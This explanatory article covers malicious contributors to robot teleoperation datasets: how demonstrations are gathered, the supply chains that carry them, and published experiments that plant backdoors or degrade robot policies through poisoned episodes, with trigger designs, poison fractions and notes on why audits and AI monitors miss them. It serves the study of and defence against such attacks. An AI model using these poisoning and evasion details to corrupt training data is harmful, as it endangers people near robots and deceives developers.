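# Malicious contributors in crowdsourced and paid robot teleoperation

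## How robot demonstrations are gathered from crowds and paid operators

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a phone, a headset, a glove or a second mechanical arm while the robot's sensors record. University laboratories and robotics companies use the recordings as training data. The person, called the operator, guides a robot arm through the same chore hundreds of times. A model, called the policy, then learns from the recordings to turn what the robot senses into movement without anyone steering. Making the recordings takes many hours of human work, so laboratories have turned to remote volunteers and contractors. Companies also buy recordings from data suppliers, which recruit their own operators.

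The engineers who train a policy may never meet the people who steered the robots. A malicious operator could record bad examples on purpose, which is a form of data poisoning. How much damage this could do depends on what the learning method extracts from a recording and on who handles the recording before training.

### What a demonstration holds and how a policy learns from it

A demonstration, or episode, is one recorded attempt at a task. RoboTurk, for example, is a Stanford system that lets people steer robots with their phones. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) recorded colour video from a camera facing the robot, and colour and depth images from a second camera overhead, all at 30 frames a second. They recorded joint and gripper readings about 100 times a second. Stanford's project web page of the same title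 also lists the poses and commands streamed from the operator's phone. Many datasets include a written instruction as well. The average RoboTurk demonstration on real arms lasted 186 seconds, which amounts to more than 5,500 frames from each camera.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to learn from such recordings: it trains the policy to reproduce the operator's actions. Suppose there are $N$ demonstrations, and demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ time steps. At step $t$ the sensors recorded an observation $o_{i,t}$ (the images, the joint readings, the instruction if there is one) and the operator caused an action $a_{i,t}$. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this loss as small as possible:

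$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big\lVert \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})-a_{i,t}\big\rVert^2,\qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i .$$

For every recorded moment, the policy predicts an action from what the robot sensed. The formula squares the difference between that prediction and the action the operator took, then averages over all moments. The operator's action counts as correct by definition, because the formula has no term for whether it was sensible or whether the task succeeded. Every moment has the same weight, so somebody who records more or longer episodes has a larger share of the sum.

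Suppose that in one kind of situation a share $p$ of the recorded actions are $a_{\text{bad}}$ and the rest are $a_{\text{good}}$. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, $(1-p)\,a_{\text{good}}+p\,a_{\text{bad}}$, so a small $p$ moves the predicted action slightly away from $a_{\text{good}}$. Some policies instead output a probability for each possible action, and engineers train them by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$. The ideal policy under that loss takes the bad action with probability $p$ in that situation. Real policies only approximate these results. The share $p$ is measured within one kind of situation, not across the whole dataset. If only one operator ever recorded with a certain object on the table, that operator supplied all the actions for those situations.

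Averaging also causes trouble when honest operators do a task differently. If half of them go around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path runs straight into it. Mandlekar and colleagues met a version of this problem when they tried behaviour cloning on a laundry-flattening task. Training on the whole dataset failed, which they attributed to the diversity of the demonstrations. They had some success only after cutting the data down to the segments in which the arm moves to a corner of the towel and lifts it. In data this varied, an unusual way of doing the task is not a sign of bad intent.

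### A RoboTurk session, from login to storage

RoboTurk began in simulation. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) designed it for ordinary crowdworkers without special hardware, so an operator needs only an iPhone and a second device with a web browser.

A session starts when the operator opens the RoboTurk website. A coordination server, which manages all the sessions, starts a separate teleoperation server for that person, with its own simulated robot arm. It then sets up one fast connection from the teleoperation server to the browser and another to the phone.

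From then on, the operator steers the gripper by moving the phone. Apple's tracking software computes the phone's position and angle from its camera and motion sensors, and the phone sends them to the teleoperation server. The server calculates where the gripper should be and which joint positions $q^*$ would put it there. It then moves the joints from their current positions $q$ towards $q^*$ at the velocity $\dot q=-k_v(q-q^*)$, where the constant $k_v$ sets how quickly the arm follows. The browser shows live video of the arm, and the phone vibrates when the arm touches something.

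After a successful attempt, the teleoperation server uploads the recording to cloud storage. The dataset leaves out failures. In the 2018 pilot, operators made 3,224 attempts at sorting objects into bins and fitting nuts onto pegs, and 2,218 succeeded, so this filter removed nearly a third of the attempts. Because the filter depends only on the result, a recording in which the arm takes a strange or needlessly risky route to the right bin would pass.

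The pilot produced 137.5 hours of data in about 22 hours of platform time because many people could steer simulated arms at once. These figures are approximate. The paper's success counts for the two tasks add up to 2,318, which is 100 more than its stated total. Its mean completion times, 147 seconds for picking and 112 for assembly, imply a little over 80 hours of data.

Mandlekar and colleagues designed RoboTurk for the kind of workforce found on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and the platform's name echoes the marketplace's. For the pilot, however, they report using remote contractors, and they thank DataTang, a data company, for making the collection possible. Nothing in the original paper supports describing the pilot's operators as Mechanical Turk workers. The difference matters because a contractor who comes through a data company has already been through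 some kind of hiring process, while a marketplace worker may have had little vetting.

The 2018 team trained its policy by trial and error rather than behaviour cloning. The policy practised on simplified versions of the two tasks, and 90% of the practice runs started from a moment sampled from a demonstration. Without demonstrations, it scored zero on both tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations, it averaged 641 out of 1,000 at sorting cans and 775 at fitting round nuts, though scores varied widely between runs. A policy trained this way starts from situations that operators reached but never copies their actions, so the same bad recording could do different amounts of harm depending on how engineers use it.

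Distance was a small obstacle. Users in California controlled robot arms simulated in a data centre in China, about 6,500 miles away, and still finished their tasks, though they took 24 to 28 seconds longer on average than with servers in Oregon. An operator can work almost anywhere with a decent connection, and commercial teleoperation now relies on this.

### Real arms, and the controls around them

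A simulated arm cannot break anything. When the Stanford group moved to physical robots in 2019, 54 people steered three Sawyer arms over one week and produced 111.25 hours of data. None of them sat in front of the robots. They searched a cluttered bin for named objects, stacked cups and bowls into towers, and spread out towels and clothes. Mandlekar and colleagues put several controls around this work:

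- Each person got a structured tutorial of about five minutes.
- The tutorial opened a supervised first hour of remote collection. After that hour, people could choose to carry on without supervision.
- The phone app checked the phone's pose, to make sure that the user held it correctly and moved slowly and deliberately.
- The coordination server placed a lock on each arm, so that only one user could control it at a time. Everyone else waited in a queue.
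- Operators had a direct line to the staff who watched the robots, so that staff could react quickly to unsafe control.

The group designed these safeguards for clumsy users, not malicious ones. They say the pose checks, the tutorial and the line to staff are there to protect the arms and workspaces from novices. They added the lock because 54 people had to share three arms. Somebody who meant harm could behave well for an hour and then work unsupervised. The pose check catches a jerk of the wrist, but not a slow, smooth movement that puts the wrong object in the box. Staff might notice that if they were watching for it. The lock ties a recording to one session on one arm, which is useful to an investigator later, but it can't show whether the phone has been passed to someone else.

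The operators also varied widely in skill, and their completion times fell steadily with practice. A deliberately poor demonstration from a newcomer would therefore have looked much like an ordinary one.

The 2019 paper lists 2,144 demonstrations for this study, while the headline figures on Stanford's project page list 2,114. The lower number is probably a mistake, because a comparison table further down the same page also lists 2,144, which better fits 111.25 hours at 186 seconds per demonstration. On either count, the average person contributed about 40 demonstrations, or just under 2% of the data.

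### The paid trade in 2026

University projects such as RoboCrowd continued to invite the public to steer robots for small rewards. Meanwhile, a commercial industry developed in at least three kinds of workplace, namely suppliers' own premises, state-backed training centres, and remote control rooms.

Encord, a San Francisco startup, is an example of the supplier's premises. The Los Angeles Times visited its test facility in Hayward, California, where staff steer robot arms inside a replica of a furnished American home and plug cables into a replica of a data-centre rack. One "senior robotic pilot", Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 per hour of training data. It names Toyota Research Institute and Weave, a maker of laundry-folding robots, among them, and keeps most of the others confidential.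 (The price is for an hour of data, so it does not compare directly with an hourly wage.)

When Flores spills the coffee, he deletes the recording of the attempt himself. His rule of thumb is that more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds make for bad data. This is sensible when staff are honest, and it means that the person who made a recording is the first to judge its quality. Encord may well check the remaining recordings afterwards. But an operator who can delete attempts can choose which ones anyone else sees, so it would be worth keeping a record of deletions.

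Compton (2026), in *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*, reported on an advertisement for people to operate four-legged robots on outdoor routes through the city. The job required no robotics experience.

Remote operators can earn far less. At Astro Robotics in Manila, about 60 people monitor robots that restock convenience stores in Tokyo and step in when something goes wrong, which is about 4% of the time. They earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World. On a 40-hour week, that is less than $2 an hour. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots in one building in Watertown, Massachusetts, with remote operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Only ten of them are in Boston, the Los Angeles Times reported. Encord plans a teleoperation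 centre in Hayward, and its co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects to move such work later to cheaper places abroad or in the American Midwest.

When a remote worker of this sort takes over to rescue a robot that is serving a customer, the recording can also become training data. Rescues happen in situations that the policy handles badly, so there may be few other recordings of them. Because of how the training loss is calculated, one person's actions have the most influence on what the policy learns in these situations.

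In China, much of the teleoperation happens on site, in centres that the state owns or backs. At the largest humanoid training centre in Beijing, each robot has its own trainer, who guides it with teleoperation equipment while the system records joint angles and grip force. Even one basic skill requires thousands of sets of data, the centre's general manager, Zhu Kai, said in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* (August 2026). The site covers 10,000 square metres and has 16 full-scale mock-ups of workplaces and homes, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Private companies run similar centres. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026), citing Rest of World, reports that one Shanghai startup has hundreds of young workers in virtual-reality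 headsets and exoskeletons.

Counts of the Chinese centres range from 24 to 60, and this seems to be mostly because sources count different things. eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* reports that more than 40 state-backed centres existed by the end of 2025, 24 of them fully running. The Standard reports at least 30 data-collection facilities in major cities by the same date. Yang's April 2026 CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, cites announced plans for at least 60 centres.

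Where operators work affects security. On-site trainers use the centre's equipment, colleagues can see what they are doing, and someone can check their identity at the door. A supplier with operators in three countries has to arrange supervision, equipment and identity checks remotely.

### People who film their own chores

News reports often group teleoperation with another new job, in which people strap a camera to their head or wrist and record themselves cooking or cleaning, without controlling a robot. Shao (2026) explains in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that these recordings contain no robot actions, and developers still have to translate the observed hand movements into actions for a robot's body. A malicious person in that job could film something misleading but could not write a command into the data, so findings about one kind of work do not automatically apply to the other.

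Filming draws by far the larger crowd. Micro1, a Californian supplier, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries who send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang, compared with the 111 hours produced in the RoboTurk week. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, plans to bring 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers into its collection scheme, Rest of World reported in June 2026. Pay usually runs from about $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. Instawork, an agency for temporary workers, offered $80 for two hours of footage in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies*, while a woman in Shandong province gets 20 yuan, about $3, for an hour of filmed housework. Chinese firms offer the same 20 yuan to people who wear sensors and recording equipment while they work in factories, shops and homes,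 also with no robot present.

Ravi Rajalingam, who founded the data company Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. This is one supplier's estimate for video, not teleoperation, and it doesn't separate dishonest work from bad luck. One couple in Pasadena lost their pay for a cooking session because steam had covered the lens. Still, a supplier that rejects half its footage has no particular reason to ask why any one clip was bad.

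Collecting video of people doing tasks by hand and collecting robot teleoperation data sometimes overlap. At Encord's facility, people in smart glasses sort plates by hand a few steps from the robot rigs. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, has tested training on human video and teleoperation data together.

### How many hands the data pass through

Encord's operators work for the supplier, which sells directly to the robot maker. The chain is longer for the Tokyo stores. Astro Robotics employs the operators in Manila. Telexistence, a Tokyo startup, designs the robots and has put them into more than 300 stores, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Telexistence has announced that it will provide its teleoperation data to Physical Intelligence, which trains its models on them. If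 those data include recordings from Manila, as seems likely, the recordings pass from Astro Robotics to Telexistence and then to Physical Intelligence before anyone trains a policy on them.

Data from robot operators may also affect robots other than the ones they were collected on. Physical Intelligence has published results for order-packing robots run by a partner, Ultra, which has its own remote intervention team. One comparison is between a model pre-trained with Ultra's data and a model pre-trained without them. Pre-training is the early, broad stage of learning on which later versions build, so a flaw introduced there could in principle reach robots that don't pack orders.

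In China, other organisations can come between a robot maker and the people who collect its data. Hu (2026) found in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* that robotics firms, data-collection firms and human-resources firms all advertise for data collectors. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports in *Embodied AI* that large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate training data for several startups. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, avoids some of these intermediaries by building its own collection facilities.

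Confidentiality makes it hard for operators and buyers to identify each other. This gives some protection, because an operator who doesn't know which company will buy the recordings will find it difficult to target a particular robot. But if the operator's identity is lost at any handover along the chain, an engineer at the buyer who finds one bad recording cannot tell who made it or which other recordings came from the same person.

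## What a malicious operator could do, and what experiments show

An engineer who cannot trace a bad recording to the person who made it will also struggle to work out why it is bad. Most bad recordings probably have innocent causes, but a few might be deliberate. The difference matters because someone who wants the robot to fail will choose where to put the bad examples and may keep going after a warning. The harm one person can do depends on access as well as motive, since people in different jobs can change different parts of a recording.

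### Why someone would supply bad demonstrations

Careless workers drop things, take detours and misread instructions. Their mistakes go in many directions, so they partly cancel out when training averages over many recordings. Workers usually make fewer of these mistakes with practice.

A worker who cheats for pay wants the most money for the least effort, and might record the same easy arrangement again and again, mark a failed attempt as a success, or hand the phone to a relative. Cheats don't care what the policy learns, but a shortcut repeated hundreds of times doesn't cancel out as random mistakes tend to, so cheating may do more damage than clumsiness. Most cheats would presumably stop if checks made cheating less profitable than working.

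A saboteur wants the policy to fail or to misbehave in a specific way, and may accept lower pay to achieve this. The motive could be a grudge against the employer or a payment from a competitor. Saboteurs have good reason to work well nearly all the time, because a good record makes their few harmful recordings less likely to raise suspicion. An average quality score is therefore weak protection against them.

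Several operators working together, or one person running several false accounts, can also defeat checks that compare workers with each other, because an odd way of doing a task looks normal if several accounts do it.

A data supplier can be dishonest too. It might sell the same recordings twice to inflate its hours, or poison data for someone else. The supplier also writes the records a buyer would use to check where a recording came from. An employee with access to the supplier's files would have much the same power, even if the firm were honest.

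A single recording rarely reveals any of these motives, because knocking over a cup on purpose looks the same as knocking it over by accident. An investigator would have to look at many recordings from the same person.

### What an operator and a supplier can change

Every operator controls the robot's movements, but what else they control depends on the workplace. The table compares an operator with someone who can edit a supplier's files.

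| Part of the recording | Operator | Supplier, or an employee with file access |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of the robot | Yes, by performing them | Yes, by having someone perform them or by rewriting the stored actions |
| Objects in view | Often, when working on site; from a distance, only what the robot can reach | Yes, by arranging the room or altering the images |
| Starting position of the arm | Often, unless the software resets the arm first | Yes |
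| Written instruction | Only where the operator types or chooses it | Yes |
| Success label, and deletion of attempts | Sometimes; at Encord, an operator deletes his own failed attempts | Yes |
| Stored images and action data after the attempt | Not normally | Yes |
| Choice of recordings that reach the buyer | Only through deletion | Yes |
| Training code and the finished policy | No | No |

To corrupt the data, an operator has to perform a bad demonstration. The system films it and logs the movements at the same time, so the two records match. Somebody who edits files can make them differ, for instance by pairing a video of normal work with different actions. Researchers edited files in most of the published attacks, so those attacks are better evidence about dishonest suppliers than about operators.

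### Backdoors from hand-steered demonstrations

Most of the recent experiments are about backdoors. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that a policy shows only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. Otherwise the robot works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

A backdoor may need only a few bad recordings, because its effect depends on the share $p$ of bad actions within one kind of situation, not across the whole dataset. If every recording that contains the trigger is bad, $p=1$ for situations with the trigger, even if those recordings make up only 1% of the dataset. A real policy might still not respond to such a rare cue, so researchers have to test this with experiments.

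*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what a malicious operator could do. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The team used LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks with 50 demonstrations for each task. People used a 3D mouse to record additional demonstrations in which the arm picked up an extra object placed in the scene instead of the one named in the instruction, which was left unchanged. These bad demonstrations made up 10% of the training data, or five or six per task.

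The main trigger was a box with a toxic-material label, which the attacker wanted the robot to pick up and put on the right-hand side of the work surface. When the box was present, the policy $\pi_0$ did this in 97.0% of trials on average, and OpenVLA, an open-source policy with a different design, did it in 58.4%. Both policies failed at the user's task 97.5% to 100% of the time. When the box was absent, $\pi_0$'s success rate on the user's task was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than with clean training, and OpenVLA's was slightly higher.

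The policy's own skill limited the harm. When the researchers used a knife as the trigger, OpenVLA completed the attacker's goal in only 25.6% of trials and tried but failed in another 59.0%. The people recording demonstrations had also found the knife hard to grasp.

Zhou and colleagues name "any individual involved in the data-collection process" as a possible attacker, which seems right for some workplaces and wrong for others. Someone who works beside the robot could add an object to the scene, while a remote operator would have to use whatever is already there. The attack's demonstrations also fail at the task in the instruction, so RoboTurk's filter for successful attempts would have discarded all of them. The attack can work only where the operator decides what counts as success or where nobody checks.

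Supplying enough data is another obstacle. In the RoboTurk study on real arms, the average person supplied just under 2% of the data, well short of 10%. On a small project, or for a rare task that only one person records, an operator could easily reach 10%.

An earlier paper, *BadVLA* (2025), reported that simple data poisoning did not work. Baseline data-poisoning attacks on OpenVLA either made the policy useless at every task or left it ignoring the trigger. The paper's own attack succeeded, but it requires control over training, which neither an operator nor a data supplier has. The two studies used different poisoned examples, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that the outcome depends heavily on what the bad episodes contain, and that a saboteur who guesses may well fail.

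### The starting position as a trigger

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger, instead of an added object. They took 100 recordings for each of five tasks on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm, poisoned 10% of the data, and trained five kinds of policy. When the arm started from the trigger position, the policies failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of attempts, depending on the task and the policy. When it started from the usual position, poisoning lowered the success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points.

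An operator could carry out part of this attack, since many operators can move the arm to a chosen position before they start recording. But Guo and colleagues also altered the recorded actions in the files, which an operator normally cannot do. An operator could instead deliberately fail at the task from the chosen position, but Guo and colleagues did not test such recordings. The attacker must also be able to put the finished robot into the trigger position. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm, a job that a contractor steering robots from another country would not have.

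The failure rates deserve some caution because the team counted any failed task as a successful attack, and their main comparison omits how often an unpoisoned policy fails from the same unusual position. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the poison. In their long simulated tasks, for example, the poisoned version of a policy called ACT failed 51.7% of the time without the trigger and 45.7% of the time with it, so the trigger seems to have done no harm.

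One side experiment bears on unplanned sabotage. When the poisoned recordings contained random movements, a policy called SmolVLA succeeded at ordinary tasks only 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 90% to 92% under the main method. An engineer running normal tests would probably have noticed the drop, so an operator who makes random movements damages the policy but does not get a hidden backdoor.

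A supplier could also use the technique honestly, by planting a recognisable response to a secret starting position and then using it to check whether another company had trained on its data without permission. In tests, Guo and colleagues picked out the right position from a set of candidates 97.3% of the time on average. A buyer who finds a hidden trigger in a dataset should therefore ask the supplier about it before assuming malice.

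### How few episodes are enough

Ten per cent of a dataset is a lot for one person to corrupt, but Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested far smaller fractions in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They trained SmolVLA, a small open-source vision-language-action model, to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square, using 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones.

The poisoned episodes were edited versions of clean ones. Each had a trigger word in its instruction, and its recorded actions held the arm in one fixed pose instead of doing the task. Each of the three policies then had 120 test trials on a real SO-101 arm, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction.

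| Poisoned episodes added | Success with an ordinary instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

In the first row, the trigger word alone cut success from about 50% to 27.8% in a policy that had never seen a poisoned episode, probably because the strange word made the instruction unfamiliar. Bühler and Schutera list this as a limitation, though elsewhere they say one poisoned episode cut success from 50% to 6.7%. The fairer comparison is from 27.8% to 6.7%, or from 25 successes in 90 trials to 6. That drop is too large to be explained by luck in the trials, but they trained only one policy for each number of poisoned episodes, so some of it could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

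The result for three episodes is more convincing. The arm moved to the fixed pose and stayed there, just as it did in the poisoned episodes. It did so wherever the trigger word appeared in the instruction, although the word had always come first in training.

The policies also failed in different ways. Besides running the robot, Bühler and Schutera compared each policy's predicted movements with 80 clean recordings held out of training, and converted the error to a score where 1 is best. With one poisoned episode in the training data, the policy scored 0.94 both with the trigger word and with ordinary instructions, although the real robot almost never finished the task when given the trigger word. With three, the score with the trigger word fell to 0.17. An engineer who only compared predictions with recordings would have missed the damage from the single episode, even if they knew the trigger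 word.

A supplier, or anyone who uploads data to a shared collection, could carry out the attack as tested. An operator who can type the instruction could add a word and park the arm, but the result might differ because the researchers also froze the camera image in the poisoned episodes. Someone must also get the trigger word into the robot's instructions later. *FlowHijack* (2026), another paper on backdoors, argues that an attacker can't easily slip such words into a user's instruction unnoticed. It also reports that vision-language-action models tend to respond weakly to subtle changes in wording, though they may respond more strongly to an odd, conspicuous word like the one in this experiment.

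It is unclear how many poisoned episodes an attacker would need in a larger dataset. LeRobot, the open-source robotics platform used in the experiment, had a community collection of about 22,900 episodes. If an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, about 1%, that means roughly 230 poisoned episodes. But Bühler and Schutera cite research in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave similarly, the number needed might stay nearly constant as datasets grow, and larger datasets would give less protection than if attackers needed a fixed share. The experiment covered one task, one policy type and one trigger word, so it can't settle the question.

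Two other results assume an attacker with more access than an operator has, so they don't show what an operator could do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the data and made a simulated robot carry out the attacker's goal in 86.4% of trials, while it still did its normal tasks 95.2% of the time. Their attacker also runs the training. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a trigger that combines an object with a phrase, tested in simulation and on physical robots. The attack replaces the recorded actions with a sequence the attacker chose, which requires access to the files.

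### Correct demonstrations that still carry a trigger

All the attacks described so far put a wrong action in the poisoned recording. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that changes only the images and leaves the actions as they were. The experiment used a simulated racing car that can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing, with demonstrations from a trained computer player rather than people. The researchers added a small visual mark to some of the images in which the player accelerated, then trained policies on the altered demonstrations by behaviour cloning.

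Altering 2.31% of the dataset was enough to teach the policies to associate the mark with accelerating. With the mark in view, the poisoned policies accelerated about 96% of the time, compared with about 31% for clean policies in the same test. Without the mark, driving scores were nearly the same, at 839 for the poisoned policies and 841 for the clean ones. The scores stayed roughly level until the researchers had altered 70% to 80% of the accelerating images, so a good test score does not show that the data are clean.

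Accelerating does little harm on a straight road. With 100 chances to show the mark, showing it at random times lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. Showing it when the policy strongly favored a different action lowered the average far below zero. The harm from a backdoor therefore depends on what the robot is doing when the trigger appears, as well as on how reliably the trigger works.

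The attack needs someone who can edit images, normally the supplier. It still matters for how a buyer checks operators' work, because every demonstration is correct. A filter that keeps successful attempts would keep all of them, and so would a reviewer who judges only the driving. An operator can't paint marks into stored images, but one who can rearrange the room might create a similar association between an object and a movement. Kalra and colleagues did not test that with people or physical objects.

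They call their work the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning. It may be the first on this type of backdoor, but researchers had worried about hostile demonstrators for some time. *Divide and Repair* (2023) presents a way to learn from demonstrations when some of the experts deliberately give wrong ones. Its tests used LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft.

### When the supplier attacks the software that makes extra data

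*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious company that sells teleoperation data. Its recordings look safe, and a policy trained directly on them would work well. The attack takes effect only if the buyer feeds the recordings into a world model.

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene. Some world models take an image and a written request, such as "pick up the toy train", and generate a video of a robot doing it. Another model then estimates which movements would produce that video. Engineers can add the video and estimated movements to their training data as though an operator had steered the robot, which is much cheaper than paying one.

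The malicious supplier makes small changes to the images in its recordings. These changes cause the world model to generate something the buyer did not ask for. In one example, the buyer requests a video of the robot putting a toy in a gift box, and the model generates a video of the robot putting a bomb in the box.

The researchers tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a publicly available world model, with nine objects that a robot could misuse. They generated 20 videos for each object under each set of conditions and judged them by eye. With an unfamiliar camera angle and a vague request, the attack worked in 42% of videos on average, ranging from 5% for a bottle of oil to 100% for a gun. With a familiar angle and a specific request, the average was about 4%, and the attack never worked for six of the nine objects. A supplier can choose the camera angle but not the wording of the buyer's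 request.

The researchers did not get as far as training a vision-language-action policy, so the experiment did not show one learning anything dangerous. The generated videos showed objects appearing from nowhere and physically impossible grasps, and the model that estimated the movements was too inaccurate in the new scenes. The researchers describe this part as a proof of concept.

The researchers did complete the attack in a much simpler setting, where a policy learned by trial and error, inside a small world model, to reach a goal in a simulated space with a single wall. They altered 5% of the starting images. Across five training runs, the poisoned policies solved the task as well as clean ones without the trigger, and shifted towards the attacker's chosen action with it. With a different world model, r2Dreamer, they had to modify the method and alter 25% of the data.

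The attacker must edit images and have full access to the inner workings of the buyer's world model, so an operator could not do any of this just by steering the robot. Rathbun and colleagues argue that such access is realistic, because world models cost so much to train that most buyers will use a public one. The immediate risk looks small, since the method doesn't yet produce usable training data for vision-language-action policies. The risk will probably grow if world models get better, and a buyer who had inspected only the original recordings would not anticipate the attack.

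### Making a policy worse without a trigger

Someone with a grudge could try to make the robot bad at its job instead of planting a backdoor, and would never need to go near the robot again. In *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Alipanah (2025) studied how much harm such a saboteur could do while having to resemble honest demonstrators.

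The thesis uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what the demonstrators were trying to achieve rather than copying their actions. The method counts features of the demonstrated paths, such as how often a path enters a particular square, and uses the counts to infer a score for each situation. It then trains a policy to get a high score.

Let $\mu_E$ be the average feature counts of the honest experts and $\mu_A$ those of the saboteur, who supplies a share $\delta$ of the demonstrations. The vector $w^*$ holds the true value of each feature, so the true value of a way of behaving is $V=w^{*\top}\mu$. The learner sees the mixture of feature counts and reproduces it:

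$$V_{\text{learned}}=(1-\delta)\,V_E+\delta\,V_A .$$

To avoid detection, the saboteur keeps the distance $\lVert\mu_A-\mu_E\rVert$ below some limit $\varepsilon$. The loss in performance is then

$$V_E-V_{\text{learned}}=\delta\,w^{*\top}(\mu_E-\mu_A)\;\le\;\delta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert w^*\rVert .$$

Alipanah derives the formula for $V_{\text{learned}}$, and the upper limit follows from it by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The limit is proportional to both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. A saboteur at this limit can do more harm only by supplying a larger share of the data or behaving less like everyone else, and either change should make detection easier.

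The simulations fit this fairly well. Alipanah and Pant (2025) report in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* that performance in Cliff World, a small grid where a wrong step brings a large penalty, fell almost linearly as either quantity grew. With 1,000 demonstrations, 10% of them malicious, the average score dropped by about 10 points. Random behaviour under the same similarity limit did less damage than malicious behaviour. When the saboteur closely imitated the experts' features, even a large share of malicious data did limited harm.

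The damage also depended on the task. In Four Rooms, a larger grid without the same heavily penalized edge, the policy still performed well unless the saboteur had both a large share of the data and a lot of freedom to deviate. By analogy, sabotage would be more worrying for a robot that carries hot liquids than for one that folds towels, but a comparison of two grid worlds is weak evidence for that.

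The simulated saboteur in these studies has the same access as an operator, adding complete demonstrations and editing nothing, but knows more than any gig worker would. It calculates the most harmful strategy from the true value of everything in the environment, the experts' behaviour and the exact effects of every action. Behaviour cloning also works differently from inverse reinforcement learning, and small errors can lead a cloned policy into situations that nobody recorded. The formula is useful for thinking about the trade-off between harm and disguise, but it does not put a safe limit on the damage to a real robot arm.

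### Can people spot the dangerous recordings?

Rathbun and colleagues justify their indirect method partly by arguing that direct attacks, which put dangerous trajectories into a dataset for behaviour cloning, are "trivial to detect via inspection". They cite *State Backdoor* and *BadVLA* as examples of direct attacks. They do not test how easily such attacks can be detected, and the other experiments only partly support their claim.

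Having a person check the video against the instruction works best for the hand-steered demonstrations by Zhou and colleagues. The instruction asks for soup in the basket and the robot picks up a different object, so anyone who reads the instruction and watches the video should notice. Software that checks only movement might not, because the robot approaches, grasps and carries the wrong object competently. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, calls the behaviour this attack produces "locally coherent".

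Watching the video would help much less against the attack by Guo and colleagues, because they tampered with the numbers. A program that checks whether the arm moved as the recorded actions commanded would have a better chance of catching it. The poisoned episodes of Bühler and Schutera would look obviously wrong to anyone who opened them, since the image never changes for the whole episode. But a reviewer who watches a random 10% of the recordings has only a $1-0.9^3\approx 27\%$ chance of seeing any of three bad ones. Bühler and Schutera call it an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor could find.

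Companies could use AI models to watch everything, but results from the world-model study are discouraging. Rathbun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and video, ten generated clips for each of their nine objects. They had already confirmed by eye that every clip showed the robot picking up the dangerous object, so people can spot such clips. Qwen3-VL correctly labelled all the clips with oil or cardboard, but only seven of ten with a gun, four of ten with a knife and one of ten with a fork. Overall, it labelled two-thirds of the 90 clips correctly. A model might do better with real recordings, because in the generated clips a knife could turn into cheese halfway through.

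The safety filter that comes with the world model also did not block the researchers' direct request for a video of a robot picking up a handgun.

An attentive person will probably recognise an openly dangerous demonstration. This is much narrower than the original claim, because it assumes that someone watches the recording, knows the instruction and can see the fault in the video.

### From the laboratory to a workplace

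A successfully planted backdoor still has no effect until its trigger appears in front of the right robot. An operator in Manila has no easy way to put a trigger object in a kitchen in another country. Backdoors seem better suited to people with access to both the training data and the robots, such as an employee who records demonstrations and works near the finished robots.

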